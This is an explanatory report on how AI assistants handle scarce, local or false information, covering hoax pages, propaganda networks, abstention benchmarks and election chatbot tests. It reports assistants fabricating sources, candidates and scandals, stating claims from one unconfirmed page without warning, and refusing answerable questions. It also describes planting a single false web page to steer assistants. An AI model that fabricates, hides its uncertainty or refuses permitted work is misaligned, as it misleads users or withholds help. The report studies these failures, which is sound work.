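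GPT-5 failed to notice 64% of the false premises, but that figure is not a fabrication rate, because it includes answers in which GPT-5 invented nothing. One altered question claimed that Jesse Jackson Jr. had died at 84 and asked for his birth name. The person who had died was his father, the civil rights leader. GPT-5 replied that the son's birth name was Jesse Louis Jackson Jr., as its sources stated, and picked the nearest option. It didn't invent a name, but failing to tell the user that the son was alive was a serious omission. The researchers also wrote the questions to mislead, so real users' mistakes might cause fewer problems.

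Mistakes in local questions could be harder for an assistant to catch. Hundreds of articles would have shown GPT-5 that Jesse Jackson Sr. was the one who had died. But if a resident asks when the Harrow Creek council approved the new swimming pool, and the council only discussed it, there may be no page that corrects the mistake. The study didn't test this kind of question.

### Articles that an ordinary search could find

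Information can also be scarce for an assistant when people can easily find it. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested eight AI search tools in February 2025 and published the results in March in the *Columbia Journalism Review* article *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*. The researchers took ten articles from each of 20 publishers, gave each tool an excerpt from each article and asked for the headline, publisher, date and link. For every excerpt they chose, an ordinary Google search returned the original article in its first three results.

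The tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly. Error rates ranged from 37% for the free version of Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. The public record was sound in these cases, but information was scarce for the tools because they could not reach it or did not search well enough.

This was partly because some publishers block AI companies' crawlers. The researchers expected a tool that couldn't open an article to decline to identify it or express doubt, but most tools rarely did either. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of its 200 articles, showed a lack of confidence in only 15 responses and never declined. It therefore gave at least 119 wrong answers with no sign of doubt.

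Microsoft's Copilot was the exception, declining more questions than it answered. None of the 20 publishers blocked its crawler, so in theory it could access every article, and many of its refusals therefore seem unnecessary.

The other tools' accuracy also didn't closely match their access to publishers' sites. Perplexity Pro correctly identified nearly a third of the 90 excerpts from publishers that had blocked it, perhaps by finding copies on other sites. ChatGPT identified only one of ten excerpts from the *San Francisco Chronicle*, which allowed its crawler and whose owner had a partnership with OpenAI. Users could not tell from an answer or a refusal whether the tool had been able to read the article.

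The paid versions, Perplexity Pro and Grok 3, got more answers right than their free equivalents, but they also got more wrong because they declined to answer less often. Of Grok 3's 200 responses, 154 cited links that led to error pages.

Tracing a quotation is an unusual task, and the researchers ran each query only once. The tools have also changed a lot since. The high scores in the BBC test a year later suggest that search has improved, although picking one of five answers is much easier than finding an exact article. Tests on election questions give better evidence of how readily different products decline to answer.

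### A month of news from Québec

Every morning in September 2025, a Canadian journalism professor asked seven AI tools, in French, to list the five most important news events in Québec that day, each with a summary and a link to at least one article. *I used AI chatbots as a source of news for a month*, which Bizcommunity republished from The Conversation, describes the results. The professor recorded 839 responses, each presumably a single news story, since seven tools and 30 mornings make only 210 requests.

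Only 37% of the responses included a complete and genuine link. In 18% of cases the tools cited no news outlet and relied on government sites, lobby groups or sources that didn't exist. The summaries were accurate in 47% of cases and only partly accurate in just over 45%.

In the most notable fabrication, Gemini reported that school bus drivers had called a strike on September 12, citing a news site called exemplefictif.ca. Neither the site nor the strike existed. A technical problem with electric buses had disrupted school transport that day. The site's address is French for "fictional example," so a reader who looked at the link might have doubted the story, but would still not have known what had happened to the buses.

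Québec has professional newspapers and broadcasters, but most news media block AI crawlers, according to the article, so some of the scarcity again came from the tools' limited access. The request may also have encouraged invention. It required five stories with a source for each, much as the restaurant audit required ten names, so a tool that had found only three had to return fewer than requested or make something up.

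A lack of sources doesn't explain all the errors, though. Grok cited a real article in the newspaper *La Presse* about asylum seekers who had traveled from Montréal to Chibougamau, a town in northern Québec, but claimed that most had quickly returned because of poor conditions. The article described the trip as a success, with job offers for 19 of the 22.

In 111 of the stories, or about 13%, the tools invented something subtler, a conclusion that nobody in the cited article had drawn. ChatGPT, for instance, wrote that an accident north of Québec City had "reignited the debate on road safety in rural areas," but the article mentioned no debate and the professor knew of none. Many of these sentences are so general that they seem harmless, but someone who lives elsewhere would find it hard to check whether people in the area are having such a debate.

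## What happens when the only page on a subject is false?

When the only page on a subject is false, AI assistants often repeat it, usually without warning that they have no other source. For *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) made up 56 claims and published one web page about each. Three assistants presented the made-up material without a warning in about 22% of their answers.

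Suppose a blog post announces that the Harrow Creek library will close permanently in June, and no other page mentions the closure. A search finds the post, and the model, much like the small models in Setiawan's experiment, has learned nothing that could contradict it. The model writes "The library will close in June" and links to the post.

When the only page on a subject is false and an assistant repeats it, the assistant is repeating a bad source, not fabricating. It isn't hedging either, because it doesn't disclose that the whole answer depends on one unconfirmed post.

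The error is in calibration. Suppose claims that appear on a single unconfirmed page are right 70% of the time, and claims that several independent pages agree on are right 98% of the time. An assistant that states both kinds without qualification is far too confident about the first. A calibrated answer would be "One blog post reports that the library will close in June, but I found no confirmation from the library."

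### One blog post about hot dogs

In February 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain published an article called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" on his personal website. He ranked himself first, citing a contest in South Dakota that never took place. Within 24 hours Google and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking to people who asked, he recalled in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*.

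Google's Gemini app and AI Overviews both repeated the ranking almost word for word, according to Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything*. Anthropic's Claude did not repeat it, though Gizmodo notes that Claude may just have been slower to pick it up. Neither article mentions an assistant warning at the time that the ranking came from a single page.

When Gizmodo asked later, Google answered that no prominent tech journalists were known for competitive hot dog eating. ChatGPT first offered a list of hypothetical champions, then, when pressed for real information, traced the story to "a single misleading or humorous source." That is a good hedge, but Germain had already exposed his own hoax on the BBC.

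Germain's second hoax is closer to local information. He wrote about the traffic officers who were best at hula-hooping, and made up the officers and their police departments. When his Scientific American interviewer searched for the subject, Google's AI summary named Sergeant Danny Chen of Portland and Officer Maria Rodriguez of Miami. No police department is likely to have published a page denying that it employs such an officer. A false claim about a small subject can therefore go uncontradicted because nobody had a reason to address it.

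Katie Notopoulos, a journalist at Business Insider, then published her own article claiming the hot dog title, but the AI still named Germain. He suspects this happened because his BBC article and several blog posts had repeated his claim, even though the BBC article explained that it was false. If he is right, debunking a false claim can make it look better supported.

### How often does a single page work?

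Germain's hoaxes show that one page can be enough, and Guerra and colleagues measured how often it is. One of their pages claimed that small aircraft are always red, and they asked why so many at the 2026 Singapore Airshow were red. They put questions about each claim to ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Perplexity's Sonar Pro in neutral, excited and skeptical tones, and got 504 answers. The matching page turned up in 31% of them, including seven answers that only listed its address, which the table leaves out.

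| Tone of the question | Answers that used the false page | Of these, answers with a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 50 of 168 | 8 (16%) |
| Excited | 55 of 168 | 14 (25%) |
| Skeptical | 44 of 168 | 18 (41%) |

Asking skeptically made a warning more likely, but most answers still had none. Neutral questions, which are presumably what most people ask about a library, got the fewest warnings.

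The website that hosted the page mattered far more than the tone or the choice of assistant. Pages on an established site turned up in 56% of answers, while pages on new sites that the researchers left for search engines to discover never did. This protects users from some hoaxes but could also hide a genuine page that a small town has just put up.

The 31% comes from questions that all included the made-up term or premise, so it is not the chance that an ordinary user will run into a hoax. The researchers were modeling someone who had already heard the claim and wanted to look it up. People often hear local rumors this way, before they search, and a question about a local business usually includes its name.

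### Websites that pose as local newspapers

Imitation local newspapers are the closest real case to false local information. In 2024 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten chatbots on false stories from a network of these papers. Sadeghi (2024), an editor at NewsGuard, attributes the network to John Mark Dougan, a former deputy sheriff from Florida. The sites had names such as "Boston Times" and "Flagstaff Post," and *AI and Data Voids* (Sadeghi, 2025) describes them as Russian propaganda fronts.

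The audit used 570 prompts based on 19 false stories, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The chatbots repeated the stories in 181 responses (31.75%), 152 times flatly and 29 times with a disclaimer.

The stories came from an influence campaign and covered topics such as supposed corruption by Ukraine's president, not local matters such as Flagstaff's city council. The audit therefore shows that chatbots could mistake a fake local paper for a real one, but it didn't measure how often they give false answers to local questions. The risk could be greater in a county without a newspaper, where no real local outlet can contradict the fake one.

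### Gaps in coverage or deliberate manipulation?

Researchers disagree about why chatbots repeat claims from such sites. The disagreement centers on Pravda, a network of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites that republish claims from Russian state media and similar sources. In March 2025 NewsGuard reported that ten chatbots had repeated the network's false claims in 33.55% of responses, debunked them in 48.22% and given no answer in 18.22%, according to infoDOCKET (2025). NewsGuard blamed "LLM grooming," which means flooding the web with a claim so that models learn it in training or find it when they search.

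In *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (*Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*, 2025), Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues instead blame gaps in coverage. In April 2025 they gave 13 prompts to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2. Five prompts came from NewsGuard's report, five matched very specific claims in Pravda stories, and three covered broad claims that major news outlets had already debunked. Each chatbot answered every prompt four times in Manchester and four times in Bern, producing 416 answers in total.

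Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim, and 34 (8%) linked to Pravda. All 34 were responses to the ten narrower prompts. If they had been spread evenly across all 13 prompts, about eight would have been responses to the three broad ones. Alyukov and colleagues conclude that chatbots cite Pravda when they can't find anything better.

That is good evidence about citations but weaker evidence about false answers. Only four answers both linked to Pravda and supported the claim, so the other 17 false answers need another explanation. Nearly all the links came from Copilot, while Gemini gave two-thirds of the false answers. Alyukov and colleagues accept that the chatbots may have invented some of the false answers, but think it unlikely that several would invent the same thing. The 416 answers also came from only 13 prompts, so they are not 416 independent tests.

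The case against grooming also depends on the assumption that successful grooming would show up across many kinds of prompts. But a campaign could flood the web with claims about everything and succeed only on subjects nobody else had written about. Alyukov and colleagues reply that a campaign aimed at gaps would concentrate on niche subjects, whereas Pravda copies almost everything. This is a reasonable point about Pravda's intentions, but flooding might fill the gaps even if nobody planned it.

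The two sides disagree less than the dispute suggests. Sadeghi's own account emphasizes data voids, and one of her examples is a false Russian media report that a Danish fighter pilot named Jepp Hansen had been killed in Ukraine. No such pilot existed, so there was no earlier coverage of him, and several chatbots repeated the story. This required both a lack of coverage and someone willing to publish a false story. The experiment by Guerra and colleagues supports the emphasis on gaps in one respect, because a single page was often enough without any flooding.

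### Why did one study find 5% and the other 34%?

The three easier prompts explain little of the difference. Even if all 21 false answers had come from the five prompts that Alyukov and colleagues took from NewsGuard, the error rate on those prompts would have been only 13%.

The difference in scoring probably explains more. NewsGuard's *AI False Claims Monitor* counts a response as misinformation if it repeats a false claim "only with a caveat urging caution," so a hedged repetition counts the same as an unhedged one. Alyukov and colleagues counted only answers that confirmed the claim.

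NewsGuard's monthly audits also use three styles of prompt. One asks about the claim neutrally, one assumes that it is true, and one is designed to elicit misinformation, sometimes by getting around a chatbot's safeguards. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* defends this by noting that some people use chatbots in these ways, but a resident who asks whether the library is closing is not trying to produce misinformation. If chatbots failed on every prompt of the third style and no others, the overall failure rate would be 33%.

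NewsGuard tests claims while they are spreading and points out that repeating a test weeks later may turn up debunkings that didn't exist before. Its rates are more relevant to breaking stories, while the Harvard study's are more relevant to claims that have been around for a while. NewsGuard also sells a product that helps AI companies block false claims, so it has a commercial interest in the problem. Alyukov and colleagues criticize NewsGuard's March report for not publishing all of its prompts.

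### When chatbots stopped declining

In its monthly audit for August 2025, NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on ten false claims, with three prompts per claim, for 300 responses. False answers rose from 18% in August 2024 to 35%, while non-responses fell from 31% to zero, according to NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025). NewsGuard attributes the change to the chatbots gaining web search and answering from unreliable pages where they would once have declined.

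Correct debunkings also rose, from 51% to 65%, so NewsGuard's combined failure rate, which counts non-responses as failures, fell from 49% to 35%. Whether the chatbots got better or worse depends on how much worse a false answer is than no answer.

Answering more questions accounts for only about half of the increase in false answers. In 2024 the chatbots were wrong in 18 of every 69 answers they gave, or 26%. If they had answered every question at that error rate, false answers would have risen to 26% rather than 35%. The other nine points could be because search led them to worse pages, because they had previously declined the harder questions, or because the new claims were harder.

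The choice of claims could easily make that much difference. A single claim that fools every chatbot on all three prompts adds ten points to the rate. NewsGuard's *December 2024 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025) reported 40.33% false answers, while the chatbots still declined 21.67% of prompts. NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) reported 20%, a month before the 35%. Comparing those two audits would suggest that false answers had halved.

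Still, chatbots also failed in August on prompts that weren't malicious. When asked simply whether the Moldovan politician Igor Grosu had likened Moldovans to a "flock of sheep," six of the ten chatbots repeated the claim as fact, The Decoder reported. The claim came from a fabricated news report.

### Tests on newer chatbots

NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — January 2026* (2026) still found false information in more than 28% of responses from 11 chatbots, including ChatGPT-5.2.

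NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a July test with more encouraging results. NPR and NewsGuard asked six chatbots two questions about each of 15 false stories from Russia, China and Iran. One question was neutral and the other assumed the story was true. The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. They did better than in NewsGuard's earlier audits, perhaps partly because this test left out the malicious prompts.

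NPR also compared the chatbots with ordinary search, which it counted as failing only when every relevant link on the first page repeated the falsehood. The chatbots left false stories unchallenged less often than search did. The AI summaries above search results did so more often, although Google's still debunked most of the stories.

Some chatbots did warn that the sources were weak. When asked how many people had signed a petition against Taiwan's president, ChatGPT hedged specifically, saying the numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts, not from audited data.

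Meta AI's hedge was much harder to find. Asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, it attributed the claim to the French magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. It didn't mention until the sixth paragraph that it couldn't find official confirmation. NPR did not count this as a debunking, which seems fair, because a user who stopped after the first paragraph would have believed the story.

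NPR also cites a working paper in which Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, and colleagues found that AI tools were wrong more often when questionable sources were plentiful and reliable ones scarce. Wack and other researchers also found that fact-checks may greatly improve a model's answers once they enter its training data. Professional fact-checkers look into stories about presidents and wars, but a false report that one restaurant is closing will probably go uncorrected until the owner notices it.

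## Which products decline and which guess?

No company's products consistently decline or consistently guess. In the newest large test of what models know from memory, two of Google's models declined most of the questions they couldn't answer correctly, while Anthropic's most accurate model guessed at most of the ones it couldn't. Less than a year earlier, Anthropic's models had been the least likely to guess on the same test.

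Companies also add rules around their models, so a product can decline a question that its model would guess at. Before three German state elections in 2024, Google's chatbot blocked election questions in the browser, but its model answered them, often wrongly, when researchers accessed it another way.

### The most accurate model is not the most cautious

AA-Omniscience, a test from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, measures factual recall without giving models any pages to read. The original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and business, according to the company's *AA-Omniscience*. Models gain points for right answers, lose points for wrong ones, and get zero for declining. Nine of the ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues reviewed don't deduct points for wrong answers.

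Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which dates from October 2026, leaves out questions that had become too easy. It gives three main figures for each model:

- **Accuracy** is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly.
- **The hallucination rate** is the share of wrong answers among all questions not answered correctly, as in the last line of the table that compared Assistants A and B.
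- **The net score** runs from −100 to 100 and appears to be the percentage right minus the percentage wrong.

Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy (68%), Gemini 4 Carbon the highest net score (54), and Gemini 4 Argon the lowest hallucination rate (4%). The approximate figures below are calculated from the published ones, assuming the net score works as described.

| | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon | Gemini 4 Argon |
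|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 68% | about 59% | at most about 48% |
| Wrong | about 22% | about 5% | about 2% to 4% |
| Declined or partly right | about 10% | about 37% | at least about 50% |
| Net score | 46 | 54 | at most 46 |
| Hallucination rate | about 69% | 11% | 4% |

Fable can lead on accuracy and still seldom decline because accuracy counts only correct answers. Out of every 100 questions, Fable failed to answer about 32 correctly and gave a wrong answer to 22 of those. Carbon failed to answer about 41 correctly but gave a wrong answer to only 5.

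Which is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. With the scoring used for Assistants A and B, Carbon scores higher once a wrong answer does a little more than half as much harm as a right one does good.

For local questions, the hallucination rate probably matters more than accuracy, because no model knows much about a small town. Suppose Fable and Carbon each answer 20 of 100 questions about Harrow Creek correctly, and their hallucination rates on the other 80 are the same as on AA-Omniscience. Fable would give about 55 wrong answers and Carbon about 9. This is only an illustration, because AA-Omniscience has no local questions and either model might decline more readily when it doesn't recognize the town's name.

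MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest hallucination rate (1%) in the original version of the test. It is a very small model that probably could answer few of the questions correctly and declined nearly all the others.

### Companies have traded places

According to Artificial Analysis (2025), Anthropic's models led when the test came out in November 2025 because they rarely guessed, while OpenAI's and xAI's models ranked where they did because of their accuracy. Google's Gemini 3 Pro then took first place with a net score of 13. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* attributes this mainly to the model's accuracy and notes that hallucination rates remained high.

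Since then, Google and Anthropic have roughly swapped places. Google's newest models now have the lowest hallucination rates, and Anthropic's have the highest accuracy. xAI's Grok 4 was the most accurate model at the launch, but in a table from earlier in 2026, Artificial Analysis listed Grok 4.20 as having the lowest hallucination rate, at 17%. A reputation for caution therefore seems to apply to one version of a model rather than to its maker.

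One reason for the changes could be that declining now counts in a ranking that developers watch. Raschka explains in *AA Intelligence Index* that Artificial Analysis' overall index gives 10% of its weight to accuracy on this test and 5% to avoiding hallucination. If the index simply multiplies each score by its weight, Carbon gets about 10.3 of those 15 points and Fable about 8.4, so the index still rewards declining, even though the heavier weight on accuracy seems to favor guessing.

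### How many good answers does caution cost?

In *LIT-RAGBench*, Itai, Hasegawa and colleagues (2026) tested whether models would decline a question even when the answer was in front of them, which AA-Omniscience does not measure. They tested 15 models, most of them from 2025. They wrote 54 questions about made-up companies and products, so that no model could answer from memory, and supplied passages that contained the answers. They then asked the same questions without the passages needed to answer them, leaving only related text. Six more questions came with contradictory or cut-off passages. They told the models to answer from the text and to say when they couldn't.

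The table gives results for the English version of the test. The counts follow from the published percentages.

| Model | Correct response when the text was insufficient (of 60) | Declined although the text had the answer (of 54) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58 | 20 |
| GPT-5 | 56 | 5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 56 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53 | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53 | 3 |
| o3 | 50 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50 | 12 |

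Claude Sonnet 4 did best when the text was insufficient, but it handled only two more of these questions correctly than GPT-5 and needlessly declined 15 more of the others. The imbalance was smaller in the original Japanese, where Claude handled three more correctly and needlessly declined six more.

Llama 3.1 8B declined 12 questions that it could have answered and mishandled 10 for which the text didn't provide enough information. Declining more often would not have solved this, because the model was bad at telling whether the text had enough information. Itai and colleagues suggest that weaker models decline when a question requires reasoning they can't do.

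Some of the needless refusals occurred because tables had been split up. When a table was too long for one passage, Itai and colleagues split it and shuffled the pieces, and nearly all the models failed to find the answer, often declining instead. This could easily affect local questions, since councils and businesses tend to publish fees and timetables as tables.

With so few questions, a gap of two between Claude and GPT-5 could be chance, but a gap of 15 is less likely to be. The researchers also used a model, GPT-4.1, to grade the answers. Claude Sonnet 4 dates from May 2025, so its caution is not good evidence of how Fable behaves.

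### When the product decides instead of the model

An AI assistant may decline to answer because its model was trained to, or because the company added a rule to the product, such as a filter that blocks certain topics, a standing instruction, or a format that replaces the written answer with links. Users usually can't tell which of the two caused a refusal.

The largest study of which products decline and which guess is AlgorithmWatch's *Large Language Models Continue To Be Unreliable Concerning Elections*. The research and advocacy group collected 598,717 responses between July 29 and September 30, 2024, around state elections in Thuringia, Saxony and Brandenburg. Its 817 prompts covered 14 topics, from voting dates to candidates' positions. The models are long out of date, but no newer study shows as clearly how product rules work.

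Google's Gemini chatbot blocked election questions very effectively in the browser, but the model answered them when AlgorithmWatch sent them through Google's API, the interface that lets other software use it. Of those answers, 45% were inaccurate before the elections in Thuringia and Saxony, and 60% before the one in Brandenburg. A company that built its own election guide on the API would not have had the chatbot's block on election questions.

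Microsoft's Copilot blocked questions less consistently. It blocked about 35% of them in August, and about 80% after AlgorithmWatch reported its findings to Microsoft. The rate also depended heavily on the topic, with Copilot refusing about 80% of questions about how to vote but only 2% of some kinds of question about parties or candidates.

This is close to the opposite of what a filter based on scarcity should do. Official websites explain how to vote, so a search can usually find the answer, but there may be very little information about a first-time candidate in a rural district. The filter evidently responded to a question's subject rather than the evidence available.

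Blocking also has a drawback. AlgorithmWatch found clear factual errors in only 5% to 10% of the answers Copilot did give, and 93% of those answers included links. If the blocked answers would have been equally good, Copilot withheld 9 to 19 acceptable answers for every faulty one it prevented. That may be worthwhile for questions about voting deadlines, but it is a high rate of unnecessary refusals.

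The models' unblocked answers are more relevant to thin information. When asked about lesser-known candidates, the models either gave no information or extrapolated from the little they had, inventing stories that sometimes included scandals. Some answers merged several people who shared a candidate's name. Models also made up full names for BSW, a new party whose initials stand for Bündnis Sahra Wagenknecht. Both errors fit the idea that a half-familiar name can keep a model from declining to answer, although AlgorithmWatch did not test that explanation.

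Chatbots may refuse a request for reasons other than a lack of evidence. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) describes a test in which NPR pressed five chatbots for candidates to vote for, and four supplied a list. A company might want its chatbot to refuse such a request to stay neutral, even when there are excellent pages about every candidate. So a product that refuses to recommend candidates may still make up candidates who don't exist.

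### Google replaces its answers with links

A product's rule about which questions to answer can also change overnight. In early 2026, States United, an American group that works on elections, was testing ChatGPT and Google's AI Overviews on questions from voters. On or around February 2, Google began replacing its written summaries with a list of links under a nine-word sentence. States United's *AI and Elections* reports that the summaries returned on some later dates and then disappeared again. On the same days, Google still seemed to give written answers on other subjects.

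Showing only links is a form of abstention because Google no longer makes a claim of its own. It also gave users more sources to check, an average of 9.6 instead of 3.7. But it removed guidance, since 55.6% of the earlier summaries had mentioned the state's official election website and none of the later replies did.

States United asked Google's AI why the format had changed, and the reasons it listed included fewer hallucinations and more revenue. The group treats this answer as Google's own explanation, which seems unwise. A model has no special access to its maker's decisions, and it is prone to inventing an answer when asked why an unannounced change was made.

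Other rules don't change the model's answer. For example, when someone asks Claude about an election, the app shows a banner that links to TurboVote, a nonpartisan service with information for each jurisdiction. The banner is useful even if the model's answer is wrong, though a reader may not realize that the answer conflicts with TurboVote's information.

### Three constituencies in Scotland

For *Electoral Hallucinations*, the British think tank Demos asked chatbots about three real constituencies on March 27, 2026, before the Scottish Parliament election. It tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Google AI Overviews, Grok and Replika, a companion chatbot. The results cover only that day, and all five services were free, according to Britské listy's *Studie odhalila, že ChatGPT a další AI boti udělali před skotskými volbami* (2026).

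Robinson, in *A Scottish Post*, a newsletter article, gives the overall error rate as 34.1% and breaks it down for four of the services.

| Service | Responses with errors | Whole number that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Replika | 56.4% | 44 of 78 |
| ChatGPT | 46.2% | 36 of 78 |
| Gemini | 21.8% | 17 of 78 |
| Grok | 8.97% | 7 of 78 |

Press accounts agree that Demos asked each service 75 questions, but 75 responses can't produce these percentages. Replika's reported rate, for example, falls between 56.0%, which would be 42 errors, and 57.3%, which would be 43. All four rates are possible with 78 responses, so Demos probably counted three more responses per service than the press accounts suggest.

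Robinson lists 55.6% of responses as entirely accurate, 25.3% as partly accurate and 8.75% as entirely inaccurate, which leaves just over 10% unclassified. Four services gave 78 responses each and a fifth gave at most 78, so the total is between 312 and 390. The only total in that range that fits all three percentages is 320, made up of 178 entirely accurate responses, 81 partly accurate, 28 entirely inaccurate and 33 unclassified.

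That would leave only eight responses from AI Overviews, five of them with errors. If this reconstruction from rounded percentages is right, Google showed a summary for about one question in ten and in effect declined to answer the rest. Such a low rate would fit Xu and colleagues' finding that summaries appear less often for politically sensitive topics.

The 33 unclassified responses may be refusals, but the percentages don't show whether they are, and this affects the ranking. If all 33 were refusals by Grok, for example, its error rate among the answers it gave would be 16% (7 of 45) rather than 9%.

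According to Local Government Lawyer, the errors included a wrong election date, a false claim that voters needed identification, an invented candidate, and invented scandals over expenses and nepotism. Britské listy attributes the invented candidate to Replika and an invented expenses scandal to ChatGPT. A false scandal is worse than most fabrications about local matters because a little-known candidate may have no other coverage to counter it.

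Poor searching probably explains some of ChatGPT's errors. According to Política Argentina's *ChatGPT, Gemini y Grok bajo la lupa*, ChatGPT's references were more than a year old in 44% of cases, so they predated much of the campaign. Grok made the fewest errors, but it often linked to irrelevant or low-quality pages, so a voter would have had trouble confirming its answers.

### Who is on the ballot?

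Shortly before the Welsh Parliament election in May 2026, BBC Wales gave six chatbots the profiles of fictional voters. BBC's *AI chatbots giving misleading voting advice in run-up to election* reports that chatbots got policy details and constituencies wrong. Robinson adds that chatbots left out real candidates and named people who weren't standing. Gemini suggested a member of the parliament who had died in 2025, and Claude wrongly claimed that Plaid Cymru's leader, Rhun ap Iorwerth, had stepped down.

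The error about the dead politician probably came from outdated information, whereas no one seems to have reported ap Iorwerth's departure. The accounts give examples rather than error rates, so the test can't be used to rank the products, although Robinson describes its results as almost identical to those from Scotland.

States United also found incomplete answers, which are harder for a reader to notice. It asked who was running for three statewide offices in Arizona, Michigan and Pennsylvania, and counted an answer as incomplete if it left out a declared candidate.

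| Office | ChatGPT, incomplete | Google AI summaries, incomplete |
|---|---|---|
| Governor | 88.9% | 44.4% |
| Attorney general | 35.7% | 42.9% |
| Secretary of state | 28.6% | 42.9% |

Every name on an incomplete list can be real, so States United did not count these answers as errors. But a voter who asks who is running will naturally assume the list is complete. The omissions were worst in Arizona, which had at least nine declared candidates for governor and more still filing. The assistants relied heavily on Wikipedia for these questions and almost never linked to the state's records. They could easily have added a specific hedge, such as "These are the candidates I found, but others can still file."

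The same study provides the best evidence that products have improved. In September and October 2025, 8.2% of ChatGPT's responses and 6.9% of Google's contained a factual error. In January and February 2026, none of the 402 responses from either product did. The drop is more impressive because the second round covered more kinds of question, but that round included only three of the original six states. At least 79 of the 402 responses consisted only of Google's links, which contain no claims and so can't contain a factual error.

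ChatGPT also declined sensibly when asked for the closest polling place, which it can't identify without an address. It mentioned the official state website in 88.2% of those responses, but in only 33.6% of its responses to the other questions. Apparently it sends users elsewhere when a needed fact is plainly missing, but much less often when its own list may be incomplete.

Newer models still invented contests and candidates in tests before the American midterm elections in November 2026. *AI Chatbots Are Making Up US Election Races* (Tech Times UK, 2026) reports that a *Washington Post* investigation of AI-generated voter guides found fictional races and misidentified candidates. *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026) describes what appears to be the same review, of 3,000 guides, and gives error rates as high as 48% on basic information.

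Assistants also still confuse people who share a name. When Forum AI, a company that evaluates models, asked why voters should support the North Carolina congressman Don Davis, Claude confused him with someone else and described him as a former school superintendent, according to UA.News' *Nearly 40% of chatbot responses about elections contained errors*. A sitting congressman gets far more coverage than most people on a local ballot, so the risk is presumably greater for a school board candidate with a common name.

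### Separating the model from its sources

When a product gives a bad answer, the cause may be the model, the search, the pages it found or the wording of the question. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) offers some ways to tell these causes apart. In June 2026, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue researchers asked six models 15 ordinary questions about voting in each of ten American states, in English and Spanish, with web search on. They then compared the answers with official sources.

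In English, 71% of the responses were accurate and complete, 16% were incomplete or unclear, 6% were outdated and 6% were inaccurate. These figures add up to 99%, so refusals, which were counted separately, must have been very rare. Current models therefore almost always answer questions about voting rules.

Comparing states helps show whether errors come from the sources or from the model. In Arizona no model exceeded 70%, and the best and worst were only 23 points apart. Five of the six gave an old deadline for fixing a mismatched signature on a mail ballot. When nearly all the models make the same mistake, they have probably found the same outdated pages, and switching to another assistant won't help.

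In Ohio, by contrast, scores ranged from 30% to 83%, and in North Carolina from 27% to 87%. Good information about these states must have been available, since at least one model found it. De la Fuente and colleagues attribute the spread to the models' differing abilities, though differences in their search tools could also explain it.

Whether a model searches also matters. Only a third of responses without citations were complete, and in Spanish fewer than one in ten were. The researchers think the model probably chose not to search in these cases. The link is a correlation, and models may skip the search more often on certain kinds of question, but it matches what Liu and colleagues found for questions about government services.

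The wording of a question can change the answer from the same model. Utah asks voters to write four digits of an identification number on a mail ballot, but officials can still count a ballot without them by checking the signature. When the researchers asked about this rule directly, 10 of 12 responses mentioned the signature check. Of 36 responses to broader questions about voting by mail, only nine mentioned the digits, and only four of those explained the signature check. A voter who doesn't know the rule exists is unlikely to ask about it directly.

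The study compares the prices of different companies' models, not one company's free and paid versions. This weakens its evidence for De la Fuente and colleagues' conclusion that voters who don't pay for a subscription are more likely to get poor guidance. All six models were the ones that companies offer consumers for free, and the prices are what a developer pays per response. Responses from GPT-5.5 cost an average of $0.175 and were complete 85.7% of the time, while those from DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.017 and were complete 51.3% of the time.

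In the Tow Center's 2025 test of news excerpts, the two paid tools declined less often than their free equivalents. This test comes closest to a fair comparison of paid and free tiers, which would put the same questions to both versions of one product.

The study can't show the effect of product rules, because the researchers tested five of the six models through an API, which can bypass the rules in the companies' apps. They tested only Meta's model, Muse Spark, through its consumer product, so its 61% accuracy is hard to compare with the others'.

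### Why do the rankings disagree?

Three election tests from 2026 allow a rough comparison of the best-known products. The consultancy Dewey Square Group ran the third for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, and its figures come from Bot Mutiny's account of the NPR report.

| Test | What counts as a failure | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demos, March | Any factual error | 46% | not tested | 22% | 9% |
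| De la Fuente and colleagues, June, English | Anything short of accurate and complete | 11% | 36% | 16% | 34% |
| Dewey Square Group, October | Wrong or outdated information | about 10% | about 33% | not given | not tested |

Product rankings differ between the two tests. ChatGPT was second worst of four in the Demos test and best of six in the June test, while Grok fell from best to the middle.

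The June and October tests agree closely about ChatGPT and Claude, though different researchers ran them four months apart. Both used questions such as how to vote and when to register, which states answer on official websites. Demos also asked about candidates and campaign issues in particular constituencies, where there is less to find. Its test is closer to what most people would call local information, and a good record on state voting rules may not carry over to such questions. OpenAI and Anthropic dispute parts of the October findings.

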